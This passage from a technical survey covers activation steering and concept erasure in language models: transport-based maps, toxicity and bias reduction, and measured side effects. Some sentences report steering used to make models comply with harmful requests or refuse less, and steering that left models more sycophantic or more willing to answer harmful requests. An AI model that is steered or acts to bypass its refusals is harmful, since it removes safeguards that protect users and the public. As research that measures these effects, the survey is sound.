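An older method, INLP, trains a linear classifier, projects out the direction the classifier uses, and repeats. INLP deleted 360 dimensions over 20 rounds to remove part-of-speech information (noun, verb and so on) from one layer of BERT, and still left some of it readable. LEACE removed all the linearly readable information by deleting 17 dimensions.

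A small movement can still have a large effect if the model relies on the concept. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase part of speech from every layer of several models, fitting each layer's map after applying the earlier ones. LLaMA-7B's loss in predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. SAL, an erasure method that ignores correlations between features, raised the loss to 3.24, and Belrose and colleagues attribute the extra loss to collateral damage. It is harder to know how much of the loss under LEACE is also collateral damage, because a model without parts of speech would predict badly even after a perfect erasure. For Pythia-12B, the loss under LEACE was 3.20, worse than the 2.66 from guessing tokens by their overall frequency.

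### Shifting one class onto another

Erasing a concept works well when the model shouldn't use it at all, as with gender in a profession classifier. It works less well for toxicity, because, as Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Representation Surgery*, a model that can't distinguish toxic from harmless text might produce more toxic text. They instead move the activations of toxic text onto those of harmless text and leave the harmless text's activations unchanged.

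If the only requirement is that the mean of the toxic activations, μ, moves to the harmless mean, μ′, the smallest change is to add μ′ − μ to every toxic activation. The displacements must average μ′ − μ, and their mean squared length equals the squared length of that average plus their variance around it, so it is smallest when every displacement is the same. Researchers were already steering models with this vector when Singh and colleagues proved that it is the least-squares optimum. Weighting some directions more heavily wouldn't change the answer, because the constraint fixes the average displacement. COAST can adjust its vector only because it doesn't require the means to match.

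A shift moves a class's distribution without changing its shape. In the example from the previous section, group B's scores follow N(50, 5²) and group A's follow N(60, 10²). Adding 10 points to every score in B equalises the means, but B's scores are still less spread out than A's, so about 31% of B would pass at the pass mark of 62.5, compared with 40% of A.

Singh and colleagues' other method, MiMiC, also matches the covariances, Σ and Σ′. Its map is

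s(x) = μ′ + W(x − μ), with W = Σ^(−½) (Σ^½ Σ′ Σ^½)^½ Σ^(−½).

With one coordinate, W is the ratio of the standard deviations, so MiMiC would double the spread of B's scores as well as shift them. This would raise the mean squared movement for B from 100 to 125 and make the pass rates equal.

This map is also the optimal-transport map between two Gaussian distributions, because a Gaussian's mean and covariance determine it completely. For other distributions, MiMiC leaves any differences in skew, clusters or tails in place. It still guarantees that, on average, activations in the same class are no closer to each other than to activations in the other class.

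Both methods require knowing which activations to move. For the biographies, Singh and colleagues trained a small neural network that recognised gender from the activation with 96.8% accuracy. They then moved the activations of male biographies onto those of female ones, rather than moving both onto a barycentre. Preliminary tests suggested that the direction made little difference.

| Model | Measure | Unchanged | LEACE | Mean shift | MiMiC |
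|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Gap in true positive rates | 0.155 | 0.137 | 0.141 | 0.093 |
| BERT | Accuracy | 79.9% | 79.7% | 79.7% | 78.5% |
| GPT-2 | Gap in true positive rates | 0.168 | 0.093 | 0.094 | 0.070 |
| GPT-2 | Accuracy | 67.6% | 67.0% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Llama2-7B | Gap in true positive rates | 0.143 | 0.133 | 0.139 | 0.085 |
| Llama2-7B | Accuracy | 78.6% | 79.5% | 79.7% | 78.3% |

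They trained the profession classifier after each change, so the modest drop for LEACE on BERT fits what Belrose and colleagues saw after refitting. LEACE and the mean shift gave nearly the same results, as expected, since both equalise the means. MiMiC cut the gap by 40% to 58% and lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Gender evidently affected the covariances too, and a classifier could use that difference.

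Steering reduced accuracy more when the concept overlapped with the task. In another test, Singh and colleagues classified the sentiment of tweets in African-American and Standard American English, and varied how often the African-American English tweets were positive. Without steering, the classifier's bias grew with the imbalance. Both the mean shift and MiMiC removed that dependence. With balanced data, steering lowered accuracy from 75.9% to 75.1%, but when 95% of the African-American English tweets were positive, accuracy after steering was 63.5%. Dialect and sentiment were almost the same property in that training data, so removing one probably removed much of the other.

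To reduce toxic text, Singh and colleagues steered GPT-2 large at every step of generation. Toxic continuations fell from 25% to 16% with the mean shift and to 9% with MiMiC. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower values usually indicate more fluent writing. The perplexity of the generated text, measured with a larger model, rose from 24.7 to 28.0 with the mean shift and to 30.7 with MiMiC. DExperts, an older method that requires extra training, did better on both measures, with 2% toxic continuations and a perplexity of 27.2. Singh and colleagues suggest that their maps fitted poorly because the maps were learned from the last token of each sentence but applied to every token.

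### A separate map for each unit

A covariance matrix for a layer with 4,000 units has about eight million distinct entries, far too many to estimate from a few hundred sentences. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by treating each unit separately. Its method, Activation Transport (AcT), uses a straight-line approximation of the quantile map from fairness repair.

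For one unit, the engineer collects its values on toxic sentences and on harmless ones and averages over the tokens in each sentence. Sorting both lists pairs the lowest toxic value with the lowest harmless value, and so on upwards. The least-squares line through the pairs, T(a) = ωa + β, is the map. A strength λ between 0 and 1 sets how far to go:

T(a, λ) = (1 − λ)a + λT(a).

This is geometric repair again, with each value moving a fraction λ of the way to its destination. Rodríguez and colleagues call the full method Linear-AcT, and the version with ω fixed at 1 Mean-AcT. They show that several earlier steering methods amount to versions of the mean shift. Because a change in one layer alters the activations in the next, they fit each layer's map after applying the maps for earlier layers. This steered models more effectively than fitting all the layers at once. When removing a concept,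 they also leave unchanged any value outside the range in their sample.

Linear-AcT roughly matches each unit's mean and spread, but not how units vary together. It can therefore miss a difference that shows only in combinations of units, as feature-by-feature fairness repair can.

The table shows results at full strength on 1,000 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. Side effects are measured by perplexity on Wikipedia and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

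| Model | Method | Toxic continuations | Wikipedia perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | None | 4.17% | 13.98 | 53.1% |
| Gemma2-2B | Mean-AcT | 0.54% | 14.21 | 51.6% |
| Gemma2-2B | Linear-AcT | 0.56% | 14.79 | 51.3% |
| Llama3-8B | None | 5.80% | 9.06 | 65.3% |
| Llama3-8B | Mean-AcT | 1.38% | 9.56 | 64.7% |
| Llama3-8B | Linear-AcT | 1.35% | 9.56 | 64.5% |

Toxicity fell by a factor of four to eight, while MMLU scores fell by one or two points. Matching the spread as well as the mean made no real difference to these results. It helped a little on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, where Linear-AcT raised Gemma2-2B's accuracy from 21.1% to 26.0% and Mean-AcT raised it to 25.1%. Its clearest benefit was making the steering strength, λ, easier to set. When Rodríguez and colleagues steered Gemma2-2B to write about a chosen concept, Linear-AcT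 worked best at about λ = 1, the value expected from theory, while Mean-AcT needed about 2.5.

AcT fits each layer without regard to what its maps do further on. LinEAS, from Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, trains all the maps together to minimise

Σ over layers and units of W₂²(steered source values, target values).

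An optional penalty on |ω − 1| and |β| pushes most units towards no change. The results below use only 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences, without the penalty. Each cell lists the values for the unchanged model, Linear-AcT and LinEAS, in that order.

| Model | Toxic continuations | Wikipedia perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 3.0%, 1.5%, 1.1% | 13.7, 13.9, 14.1 | 61.0%, 60.1%, 60.0% |
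| Gemma2-2B | 4.0%, 1.6%, 0.7% | 14.8, 14.8, 15.5 | 53.0%, 52.4%, 52.2% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 4.3%, 2.2%, 2.3% | 8.5, 8.7, 8.4 | 48.3%, 47.7%, 48.1% |
| Qwen-7B | 3.9%, 2.3%, 1.9% | 10.7, 10.8, 10.8 | 74.3%, 73.6%, 73.6% |

LinEAS reduced toxicity further on three of the four models, with similar side effects. With the penalty on, changing about 1% of the units in Qwen-7B reduced toxicity about as much as changing all of them, and both side-effect measures improved.

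LinEAS maps also interfered with each other less than Linear-AcT maps did. When the researchers applied the maps for two concepts together, such as "night" and "elephant", both concepts appeared in 19% of texts with LinEAS and in 1.3% with Linear-AcT. Linear-AcT was slightly better at producing a single concept.

The same experiments show why a toxicity score means little without a measure of side effects. Applying CAA, a mean-shift method, at every layer reduced DeepSeek-7B's toxic continuations to 0.07%, but this was because the model rarely produced coherent text. Wikipedia perplexity rose above 1,000, and MMLU accuracy fell to 23%, about the level of guessing. CAA computes each layer's shift separately, so the shifts probably added up across layers.

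### Many vectors instead of one

Toxic comments include threats, slurs and obscenities, and their activations may lie in different regions. Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, argue that one vector can't suit them all. Their method, CHaRS, divides the toxic and the harmless activations into clusters, modelling each class as a mixture of Gaussians. It then solves an optimal-transport problem to determine how much of each toxic cluster should go to each harmless one. The displacement for a toxic cluster runs from its centre to the average of its destinations. During generation, CHaRS shifts each activation by a weighted mix of these displacements, giving more weight to nearby clusters.

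On Qwen2.5-7B, toxic continuations fell from 3.43% to 1.80% with Linear-AcT and to 1.03% with CHaRS. The gains on Llama3-8B (1.93% to 1.23%) and Gemma2-2B (0.67% to 0.53%) were smaller. CHaRS had slightly worse Wikipedia perplexity and MMLU scores than Linear-AcT on all three models, although Abdullaev and colleagues report no loss of general ability. On Gemma2-2B, for example, MMLU was 53.0% without steering, 51.8% with Linear-AcT and 50.7% with CHaRS.

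They didn't compare CHaRS with a plain mean shift on toxicity. Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, made that comparison in October 2026 and also proved why the two could be hard to tell apart. Let pᵢ be the share of toxic activations in cluster i, Dᵢ the cluster's displacement and Δ the ordinary difference of means. Then, whatever the transport plan,

Σ pᵢDᵢ = Δ.

Every plan has to fill each harmless cluster in proportion to its share of the harmless activations, so the average destination is always the harmless mean. Suppose half the toxic activations are at 0 and half at 10, and half the harmless ones are at 2 and half at 6. Moving each toxic cluster to the nearest harmless cluster gives displacements of +2 and −4. Moving both toxic clusters to the overall harmless mean of 4 gives +4 and −6. The average displacement is −1 in both cases, which equals the harmless mean minus the toxic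 mean.

CHaRS can therefore differ from a mean shift only if the weights for an activation differ from the cluster shares. Under the released code's default settings, the weights barely differ from the shares, because the code clusters the averages of whole texts, and a single token is almost equally far from all the cluster centres. The average movement was within 3% of the difference of means. Makarov ran CHaRS and Mean-AcT at every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B, at two strengths. In all eight tests, the two methods were equivalent within preset margins of 10% for toxicity and 2% for perplexity.

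Makarov then built a version that does treat tokens differently, with 32 clusters of individual tokens and nearly all the weight on the closest ones. At high strength, it left 37–39% less toxicity than the mean shift on Gemma and 51–61% less on Granite. It made the text less fluent than the mean shift did at the same strength, but slightly more fluent than a mean shift strong enough to reach the same toxicity. Part of the gain may come from a better single vector rather than from using many vectors, because a control map built from the same clusters, which moved almost every token identically, also left about 30% less toxicity than the mean shift. The evidence was also weaker on Gemma, where only one of two other toxicity classifiers confirmed the improvement. At high strength, every map, including the mean shift, raised perplexity on harmless prompts by 23–37%.

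These tests covered only toxicity, on models with about two billion parameters, so they don't rule out the larger gains that Abdullaev and colleagues report for bigger models, or their results on making models comply with harmful requests. In the compliance experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, a single vector succeeded on 95 of 104 held-out prompts and CHaRS on 99. Pairing each cluster with its nearest neighbour, without optimal transport, succeeded on 98 with its best number of clusters. Clustering may help there, but one extra prompt is very weak evidence that the transport plan does.

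Makarov also found a setting in which the text broke down while perplexity, the usual measure of fluency, improved. When the transport plan spread each toxic cluster too evenly over the harmless ones, Gemma began to repeat fragments such as "of the. the." The share of distinct four-word sequences fell from about 0.9 under the mean shift to 0.53. Yet perplexity fell from 7.0 to 6.5 between strengths 2 and 3, because loops of short words are easy to predict.

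### Fairness without identical groups

Fairness does not always require making two groups' distributions identical. In *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness*, Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) call a distribution ideal if the best classifier for it is already exactly fair, whatever the relative costs of the two kinds of error. They look for the ideal distribution with the least KL divergence from the original.

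For example, suppose half the people in each group are qualified. In group A, qualified people's scores follow N(60, 10²) and unqualified people's follow N(40, 10²). In group B, the distributions are N(40, 5²) and N(30, 5²). The best classifier that knows each person's group passes people above 50 in A and above 35 in B. It passes 84% of the qualified and 16% of the unqualified in both groups. This classifier is already fair, so the nearest ideal distribution is the original one. The barycentre repair would still move scores by a root mean square of 8.3 points, without changing any of the classifier's decisions.

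When scores are normally distributed, Sharma and colleagues show that a distribution is ideal for equal opportunity (equal true positive rates) exactly when three things are the same in both groups:

- the distance between the qualified and unqualified means, in standard deviations of the qualified scores
- the ratio of the two standard deviations
- the share of people who are qualified

Under these conditions, the best classifier also satisfies demographic parity and equalised odds. The conflict between those criteria disappears because it came from unequal shares of qualified people between groups. The repair may therefore have to change those shares in the data, but this doesn't change how many real applicants would repay a loan.

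Minimising KL divergence also leads to different movements from optimal transport. Moving the mean of a Gaussian with covariance Σ by δ gives a KL divergence of ½δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, which measures the movement relative to the existing spread. For a 5-point move, the divergence is 0.125 when the standard deviation is 10 and 0.5 when it is 5, while the squared distance is 25 in both cases. Finding the nearest ideal distribution is a non-convex problem in general, but it becomes easy if only the disadvantaged group's distribution may change.

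Sharma and colleagues consider only the best classifier because making every possible classifier fair would require the groups to have nearly identical distributions, which they regard as absurd. As a result, the guarantee doesn't cover a poorly trained classifier or one that can't use group membership. In the example, a single cut-off of 50 would pass half of group A and hardly anyone in group B. The method also relies on the activations following a known family of distributions, such as the Gaussian. They report that, in their own tests on language models, it reduced bias in predicting occupations from biographies without much loss of accuracy.

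### Equalising a model's decisions

Matching activations doesn't guarantee that a model's decisions will balance. In *DSO*, Monteiro Paes, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) studied this mainly in models that answer questions about images. If a visually impaired user asks which of two people is the doctor, a biased model may pick the man. For each occupation, Monteiro Paes and colleagues subtracted the rate of answers that go against the stereotype from the rate of answers that follow it. They found that existing steering methods reduced the average difference across occupations but often made the differences within individual occupations worse.

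This can happen because positive and negative differences cancel. Suppose a model favours men by 40 percentage points for both doctors and nurses. This follows the stereotype for doctors but goes against it for nurses, so the differences are +40 and −40 and average zero. If steering doubled both, the average would still be zero. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore average the absolute values, and that average would rise from 40 to 80. A vector that moves every activation the same way is poorly suited to this problem, since fixing it means pushing some occupations one way and others the opposite way.

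Direct Steering Optimization gives each unit a scale and a shift, as AcT does, but learns the values by reinforcement learning. An answer gets a reward of −1 if it matches the stereotype direction that the model currently favours for that occupation and +1 if it doesn't, which pushes the answers for each occupation towards balance. A penalty keeps most units unchanged, and a hard limit on the KL divergence from the original model restricts how far the steered model's answers can move.

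They report a better trade-off between bias and general ability than earlier steering methods, while changing less than 0.005% of parameters. The method targets the model's decisions rather than the shape of its activations, which removes one source of mismatch. However, the KL limit covers only the prompts on which the engineer measures it, so a model could stay within the limit on questions about doctors and nurses and still change more on other tasks.

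## Steering vectors and the other behaviours they change

Engineers usually add a mean shift to the activations of every prompt, not just the class of text they want to change, and raise its strength until the behaviour they want appears. A vector meant to shorten answers then acts on requests for code, stories and medical advice, and it may also change how expert or cautious the answers are.

### Building a vector and adding it

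Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, use the example of making a model safer when users ask it to run computer commands. An engineer runs a set of safe prompts and a set of malicious ones through the model and records their activations at one layer. The steering vector v is the mean activation for the safe prompts minus the mean for the malicious ones. When the model answers a new prompt, the engineer adds the vector to the activations at that layer:

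h ← h + αv.

The number α is the steering strength, and a negative α weakens the behaviour. Singh and colleagues proved that at α = 1 this is the smallest shift that makes the two means equal, but their result doesn't cover what the shift does to other prompts.

The vector also picks up anything else that differs between the two sets. If the safe prompts happen to be longer, v will partly represent length. Averaging over many prompts removes the quirks of individual prompts, but not a consistent difference between the sets.

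Engineers choose which layer to steer by testing several. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) looked for the layers where steering reliably changed the intended behaviour and picked one near the middle of that range, such as layer 16 of 34 in Gemma-3-4B. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) tried layers from a quarter to four fifths of the way through each model, with steering strengths from −3 to 3, and kept the combination that worked best on validation data.

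### Why stronger steering costs fluency

Taimeskhanov and colleagues explain the cost of strength with a simplified model, in which a single matrix turns the activation into a raw score for each token and training has fitted the data perfectly. Let M(z) be the average log-probability of token z after the safe prompts minus its average after the malicious ones. Raw scores equal log-probabilities up to a constant, so adding αv raises the score of z by αM(z), again up to a constant. The new probability is

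p_α(z) = p(z) · exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) · exp(αM(z′)),

where the sum runs over all tokens z′.

This has the same form as the minimum-KL solution of Khalifa and colleagues. Among all distributions with the same average M, it is the closest to the original in KL divergence. So in this idealised setting, steering at any strength changes the next-token probabilities as little as possible for the average M it produces, but it can still ruin the text.

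A token's probability rises with α while its M is above the current average over all tokens, and falls once the average exceeds its M. The average keeps rising, so most tokens become more likely at first and then less likely. Only the tokens with the highest M keep becoming more likely. The table shows this for three tokens.

| Token | M | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
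| Strongly linked to the concept | 2 | 5% | 21% | 52% | 91% |
| Weakly linked | 1 | 25% | 39% | 35% | 8% |
| Unrelated | 0 | 70% | 40% | 13% | 0.4% |

At steering strengths of 1 or 2, the model favours words linked to the concept, but its word choice still varies. At 4, it picks the same token nine times out of ten, regardless of context. Taimeskhanov and colleagues call the useful range in between a "sweet spot". It varies with the prompt, so no single strength suits every prompt. They confirmed the predicted patterns on eleven language models, although their theory treats each concept as a fixed set of words, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

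Experiments show the same trade-off. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that success and side effects generally rise together with steering strength. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) summarises early tests in which large strengths degraded open-ended text, while strengths of 1 and −1 lowered MMLU scores by only a couple of points. It also reports that steering moved the behaviour the wrong way on some prompts. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (Bas and Novak, 2025) reports larger losses. Across all its trials, steered answers averaged 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence, while answers from models given instructions on how to behave scored about 80 and 88.

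### Keeping the activation's length

Adding a steering vector usually lengthens the activation as well as changing its direction. In most current language models, each layer adds its output to a running activation, so if steering triples the length of that activation, the outputs of later layers are about a third as large relative to it. Rotation methods avoid this by changing only the activation's direction.

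Let h be the original activation and d the target direction, both scaled to length 1, and let c be the alignment the engineer wants, measured as the cosine of the angle between the new activation and d. Spherical linear interpolation, or Slerp, rotates h straight towards d and stops at

x = c·d + √(1 − c²)·u,

where u is the part of h perpendicular to d, rescaled to length 1. The method then restores the activation's original length.

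An alternative called Angular Steering rotates every activation within the same fixed plane and leaves the part outside that plane unchanged, so it can't always reach the alignment the engineer asks for. On Gemma-2-9B-IT, Nguyen and colleagues found that plain addition succeeded 30–40% of the time but lowered benchmark performance by 10–20%. Angular Steering preserved performance but succeeded less than 10% of the time.

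An activation of normal length can still be unlike anything the model computes on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* distinguishes two kinds of unnatural activation. "Harmless" ones differ from natural activations only in directions that don't affect behaviour. "Pernicious" ones activate hidden pathways and can cause dormant changes in behaviour. An engineer can't determine from an activation's length which kind a rotation has produced.

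### Steering only the inputs that call for it

A model doesn't need steering away from toxicity while it summarises a tax form. Conditional methods therefore add a test that decides when to steer. One called CAST compares the prompt's activation with a reference direction and steers only if the two are similar enough. Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering (DSAS) makes the decision separately for every token and can also steer by a partial amount. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, define it as

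new activation = (1 − g)·t + g·T(t),

where t is the token's activation, T is any existing steering method and g is a gate between 0 and 1.

The gate is a logistic regression that estimates how likely an activation is to come from unwanted text. In the toxicity experiments, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues trained it on 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences. They averaged the activations over each sentence because a toxic sentence contains many harmless words and the individual tokens weren't labelled. The harmless sentences are a control set, separate from the examples of the behaviour that steering should produce. This separation matters when the target is narrow. If the goal is to make a model refuse one kind of request, the target examples are refusals, but steering should leave all text unrelated to that kind of request unchanged.

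To make the comparison fair, each method was judged by the lowest toxicity it could reach without raising perplexity on Wikipedia by more than 5% or lowering MMLU by more than 3%. The previous section described CAA, the mean-shift method, and LinEAS, which uses jointly trained maps. MERA scales the change by the distance from a classifier's boundary, and AlphaSteer learns a transformation that should have almost no effect on harmless inputs.

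| Method | Toxicity, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Toxicity, Gemma2-2B | Toxicity, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| CAA | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| CAA with DSAS | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |
| LinEAS | 9.8% | 6.5% | 15.6% |
| LinEAS with DSAS | 4.0% | 2.3% | 12.8% |
| CAST | 11.5% | 14.1% | 11.1% |
| MERA | 13.2% | 4.6% | 15.3% |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4% | 6.9% | 16.3% |

The gate helped both steering methods on all three models. CAST did better than LinEAS with DSAS on the largest model but barely worked on Gemma.

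In another test, they steered a model away from bananas, using refusals as the target, and then gave the steered models the opening of a fairy tale. Without the gate, two of the three steering methods continued it as programming text, and the third wrote about an ancient Chinese text. With the gate, all three told a story about an old man, as the unsteered model did. But the gate doesn't reduce side effects on the inputs it does steer. When a prompt was about a monkey eating bananas, one gated method still produced a continuation about text files.

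### Weighting movement by direction

Slerp treats all directions equally, but some directions matter to many more features of the text than others. COAST, the method from Nguyen and colleagues that the first section introduced, takes this into account. Its collateral damage is the expected squared movement along the directions f of unrelated features. If Σ is the average of ffᵀ over those directions, the problem becomes

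minimise (x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h), subject to ‖x‖ = 1 and dᵀx = c.

The second constraint fixes the alignment with the target. Without it, the method could reduce the damage simply by steering less.

If d is the north pole of a globe, all activations with alignment c lie on one circle of latitude. Slerp moves h along its meridian to the nearest point on that circle. COAST starts there and searches around the circle for the point with the least damage. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the continuous version of this search reaches the global minimum. In practice, a few discrete steps are enough, and they slow text generation by 0.9–4%.

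In a three-dimensional example, let d = (1, 0, 0), h = (0, 1, 0) and c = 0.6. Slerp moves the activation to (0.6, 0.8, 0). Suppose the first and third coordinates tend to rise together, with Σ₁₃ = 0.8, ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. COAST then moves the activation to about (0.6, 0.72, −0.35). This movement is 18% longer than Slerp's but causes 44% less damage by the weighted measure, because the drop in the third coordinate offsets the rise in the first for features that depend on both.

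If Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix, the damage depends only on how far the activation moves, and COAST reduces to Slerp. Nguyen and colleagues show that Slerp is also the best choice for limiting the worst possible damage to any single feature, as long as all the features are perpendicular to d or nearly so. COAST can improve on Slerp only when features overlap or cluster in some directions.

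Nguyen and colleagues estimate Σ using the second-moment matrix of activations on general text. An alternative is to train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many candidate features, and weight each feature by how strongly it activates on ordinary text. This requires an autoencoder for every steered layer and treats the features as if they never occurred together. The second-moment matrix avoids both problems, but it gives little weight to behaviour that rarely appears in ordinary text, even if that behaviour is important, such as refusing a dangerous request.

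COAST raised steering success by up to 30% over Angular Steering, and its accuracy was up to 20% higher than that of plain addition at the same success rate. Slerp is a more informative comparison than these simpler baselines because it differs from COAST only in the weighting. The table gives averages over the full range of steering strengths.

| Model | Success, Slerp | Success, COAST | Accuracy, Slerp | Accuracy, COAST |
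|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7% | 52.1% | 66.0% | 65.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.7% | 54.8% | 60.1% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.6% | 6.9% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.3% | 19.5% | 71.9% | 72.2% |

Most of the improvement over addition evidently came from rotating, and the weighting added little. The most consistent sign of a benefit from weighting was on school-level maths problems, where COAST beat Slerp on all four models by 0.3 to 2.3 points. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that COAST sometimes loses because its search steps are too large.

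The correlation between weighted damage and accuracy on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which is stronger than −0.9, may mostly reflect steering strength. On that model, minimising weighted damage at a fixed alignment gave the same average accuracy as Slerp, so there is little evidence that weighted damage predicts which of two equally strong interventions is safer.

The same idea can improve the examples that define the target. In *Steering by Influence*, Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026) argue that plain averages mix the concept with noise and that a few tokens dominate them. They instead weight each example by an influence score, which estimates how much training on it would strengthen the concept. The score gives less weight to parameter changes that would also strongly alter the model's predictions on reference text. They report better steering than earlier transport methods on toxicity, truthfulness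 and writing about chosen objects, while largely preserving perplexity and MMLU scores.

### Measuring 67 behaviours at once

A few benchmarks can't show which other behaviours a vector changes, so Ong and colleagues listed 67 behaviours, from concision and empathy to detecting harmful intent, and measured how steering each one affected all the others. They tested Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each model, 47 to 52 of the vectors reliably changed their own behaviour. The researchers kept only these vectors but still measured side effects on the remaining behaviours.

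The experiment used 96 prompts from six kinds of situation, including ambiguous requests, coding problems and angry complaints, to give the behaviours a chance to appear. For each vector, Ong and colleagues found the widest range of strengths at which the text didn't break down, allowing perplexity to rise by at most 20%. They then generated four answers per prompt at each of five strengths, and another language model scored every answer on every behaviour, mostly from 1 to 4. They estimated the effect of steering behaviour A on behaviour B by fitting a straight line to B's scores across the five strengths. These effects form a cross-effect matrix, which took about 128,000 answers per model to fill.

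Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, so a typical vector changed 22 to 33 behaviours besides its own. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of strengths. The largest, on Gemma-3-4B, was a 1.09-point rise in the score for initiative when the model was steered to explain its policies clearly. Random directions changed scores by about 0.007. The text was still fluent at these strengths, so a fluency check would have missed the side effects.

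The side effects were correlated, and a single pattern explained about 64% of the variance in each model's matrix. This pattern ran from short, bare answers to long ones with initiative, explanations and examples. In unsteered answers, the strongest pattern explained only 8.6–10% of the variance, so the main pattern came from steering and not from the choice of behaviours. Length alone accounted for at most 19% of the measured effects. About half of the significant effects stayed much the same after Ong and colleagues removed the main pattern, so correcting for long-windedness would still leave many side effects.

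The effect of steering behaviour A on behaviour B also often differed from the effect of steering B on A. Among pairs where both effects were significant, 18–26% had opposite signs. On Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering it to disclose uncertainty made it less thorough.

This is a serious problem for the usual safety check, which compares two steering vectors by the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is the same in both directions, so it can't correctly predict both effects in such a pair. Across all the pairs, similarity between vectors explained at most 23% of the variance in side effects, even with the best of several formulas for each model. The cosine with the refusal vector did not usefully predict how steering would affect refusals. COAST's damage measure has a related limitation. It adds up squared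 movement at the steered layer, ignoring the direction of each change and how later layers process it.

### Forecasting side effects before steering

Ong and colleagues also built a forecast that doesn't use steered text. They collected between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary answers from each model, recorded activations at the steered layer and at a layer four or five further on, and scored the answers on all 67 behaviours.

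From this data they learned two things. The first is a matrix W that predicts the later activation from the earlier one. The second is a probe for each behaviour j, a vector r_j whose dot product with the later activation predicts the behaviour's score. If v_i is the steering vector for behaviour i, then Wv_i is the change it should cause at the later layer, and the predicted effect on behaviour j is

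(Wv_i) · r_j.

The forecast can be asymmetric because it represents the steered behaviour by a steering vector and the affected behaviour by a probe. Suppose the steering vectors for thoroughness and for disclosing uncertainty are (1, 0) and (0, 1), their probes are (1, −0.5) and (0.5, 1), and W leaves vectors unchanged. The forecast is then that steering towards thoroughness raises disclosure by 0.5, while steering towards disclosure lowers thoroughness by 0.5. The cosine between the two steering vectors is zero, which would suggest no effect in either direction.

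Ong and colleagues tested the forecast on vectors whose measured effects they had held back. They included only behaviours that the probes could detect reliably, which left 37 to 46 per model. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. The forecast got the direction right 68–78% of the time for the tenth of side effects it predicted to be largest. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right 50–58% of the time.

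The forecast was worse at predicting how much each behaviour would change. Ranking behaviours by how much they had changed under other vectors would work better, because some behaviours are sensitive to almost any steering, but this requires an existing set of steering experiments. Most of the forecast's error seems to come from the probes, since replacing Wv_i with the actual change in activation after steering improved the results only slightly.

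All the scores also come from a language model. A second model from another family gave similar scores to the answers it rescored, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Agreement with people was less certain. One of the researchers rated 15 of the most important behaviours without seeing the model's scores, and the two sets of ratings met the researchers' preset standard for agreement on only four. The forecast can therefore help choose which behaviours to test, but it can't replace the tests.

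### Effects on safety behaviour

Steering may most disturb behaviours that standard ability tests don't measure. Siu and colleagues tested five steering methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They steered each model to refuse less, make up fewer facts or show less social bias, and measured the effects across 18 datasets. They calculated side effects as the root-mean-square change in score on the datasets that weren't the target, so improvements counted as well as losses.

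Average side effects on reasoning were below 2% in every case, so tests of reasoning alone would have missed the larger effects on other behaviour. Average side effects on social behaviour, such as flattering users or encouraging them to keep chatting, and on moral and political judgement exceeded 10% on Llama and were about 5% on the other two models. In the worst cases, social behaviour deteriorated by 76% and moral judgement by 26%. Steering to reduce made-up facts moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right.

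By default, Siu and colleagues rejected any combination of layer and strength that changed the next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions by an average KL divergence of more than 0.1. Without this limit, steering reduced refusals and made-up facts more effectively, but side effects often more than doubled. KL divergence on ordinary prompts therefore tracks some of the damage, but substantial side effects remained even with the limit.

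Conditional steering often matched the effectiveness of unconditional steering with fewer side effects. It failed for bias because the bias questions were too similar to the ordinary prompts used to set the gate, so the gate turned steering on when it should have stayed off. When the aim was only to stop Llama from contradicting the text it had been given, conditional steering also made its answers less moral and more prejudiced, and made it more likely to answer harmful requests.

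Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026), propose checking three kinds of specificity. General specificity means that the model keeps its fluency and unrelated abilities, and control specificity means that it keeps properties closely related to the target. The third kind is robustness. They found that if robustness isn't tested, steering methods can look reliable even when they have made a model less safe. For instance, a vector that stops a model refusing harmless questions should be tested on harmful requests in unusual wordings as well as plain ones.

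### Bias steering in fine-tuned models

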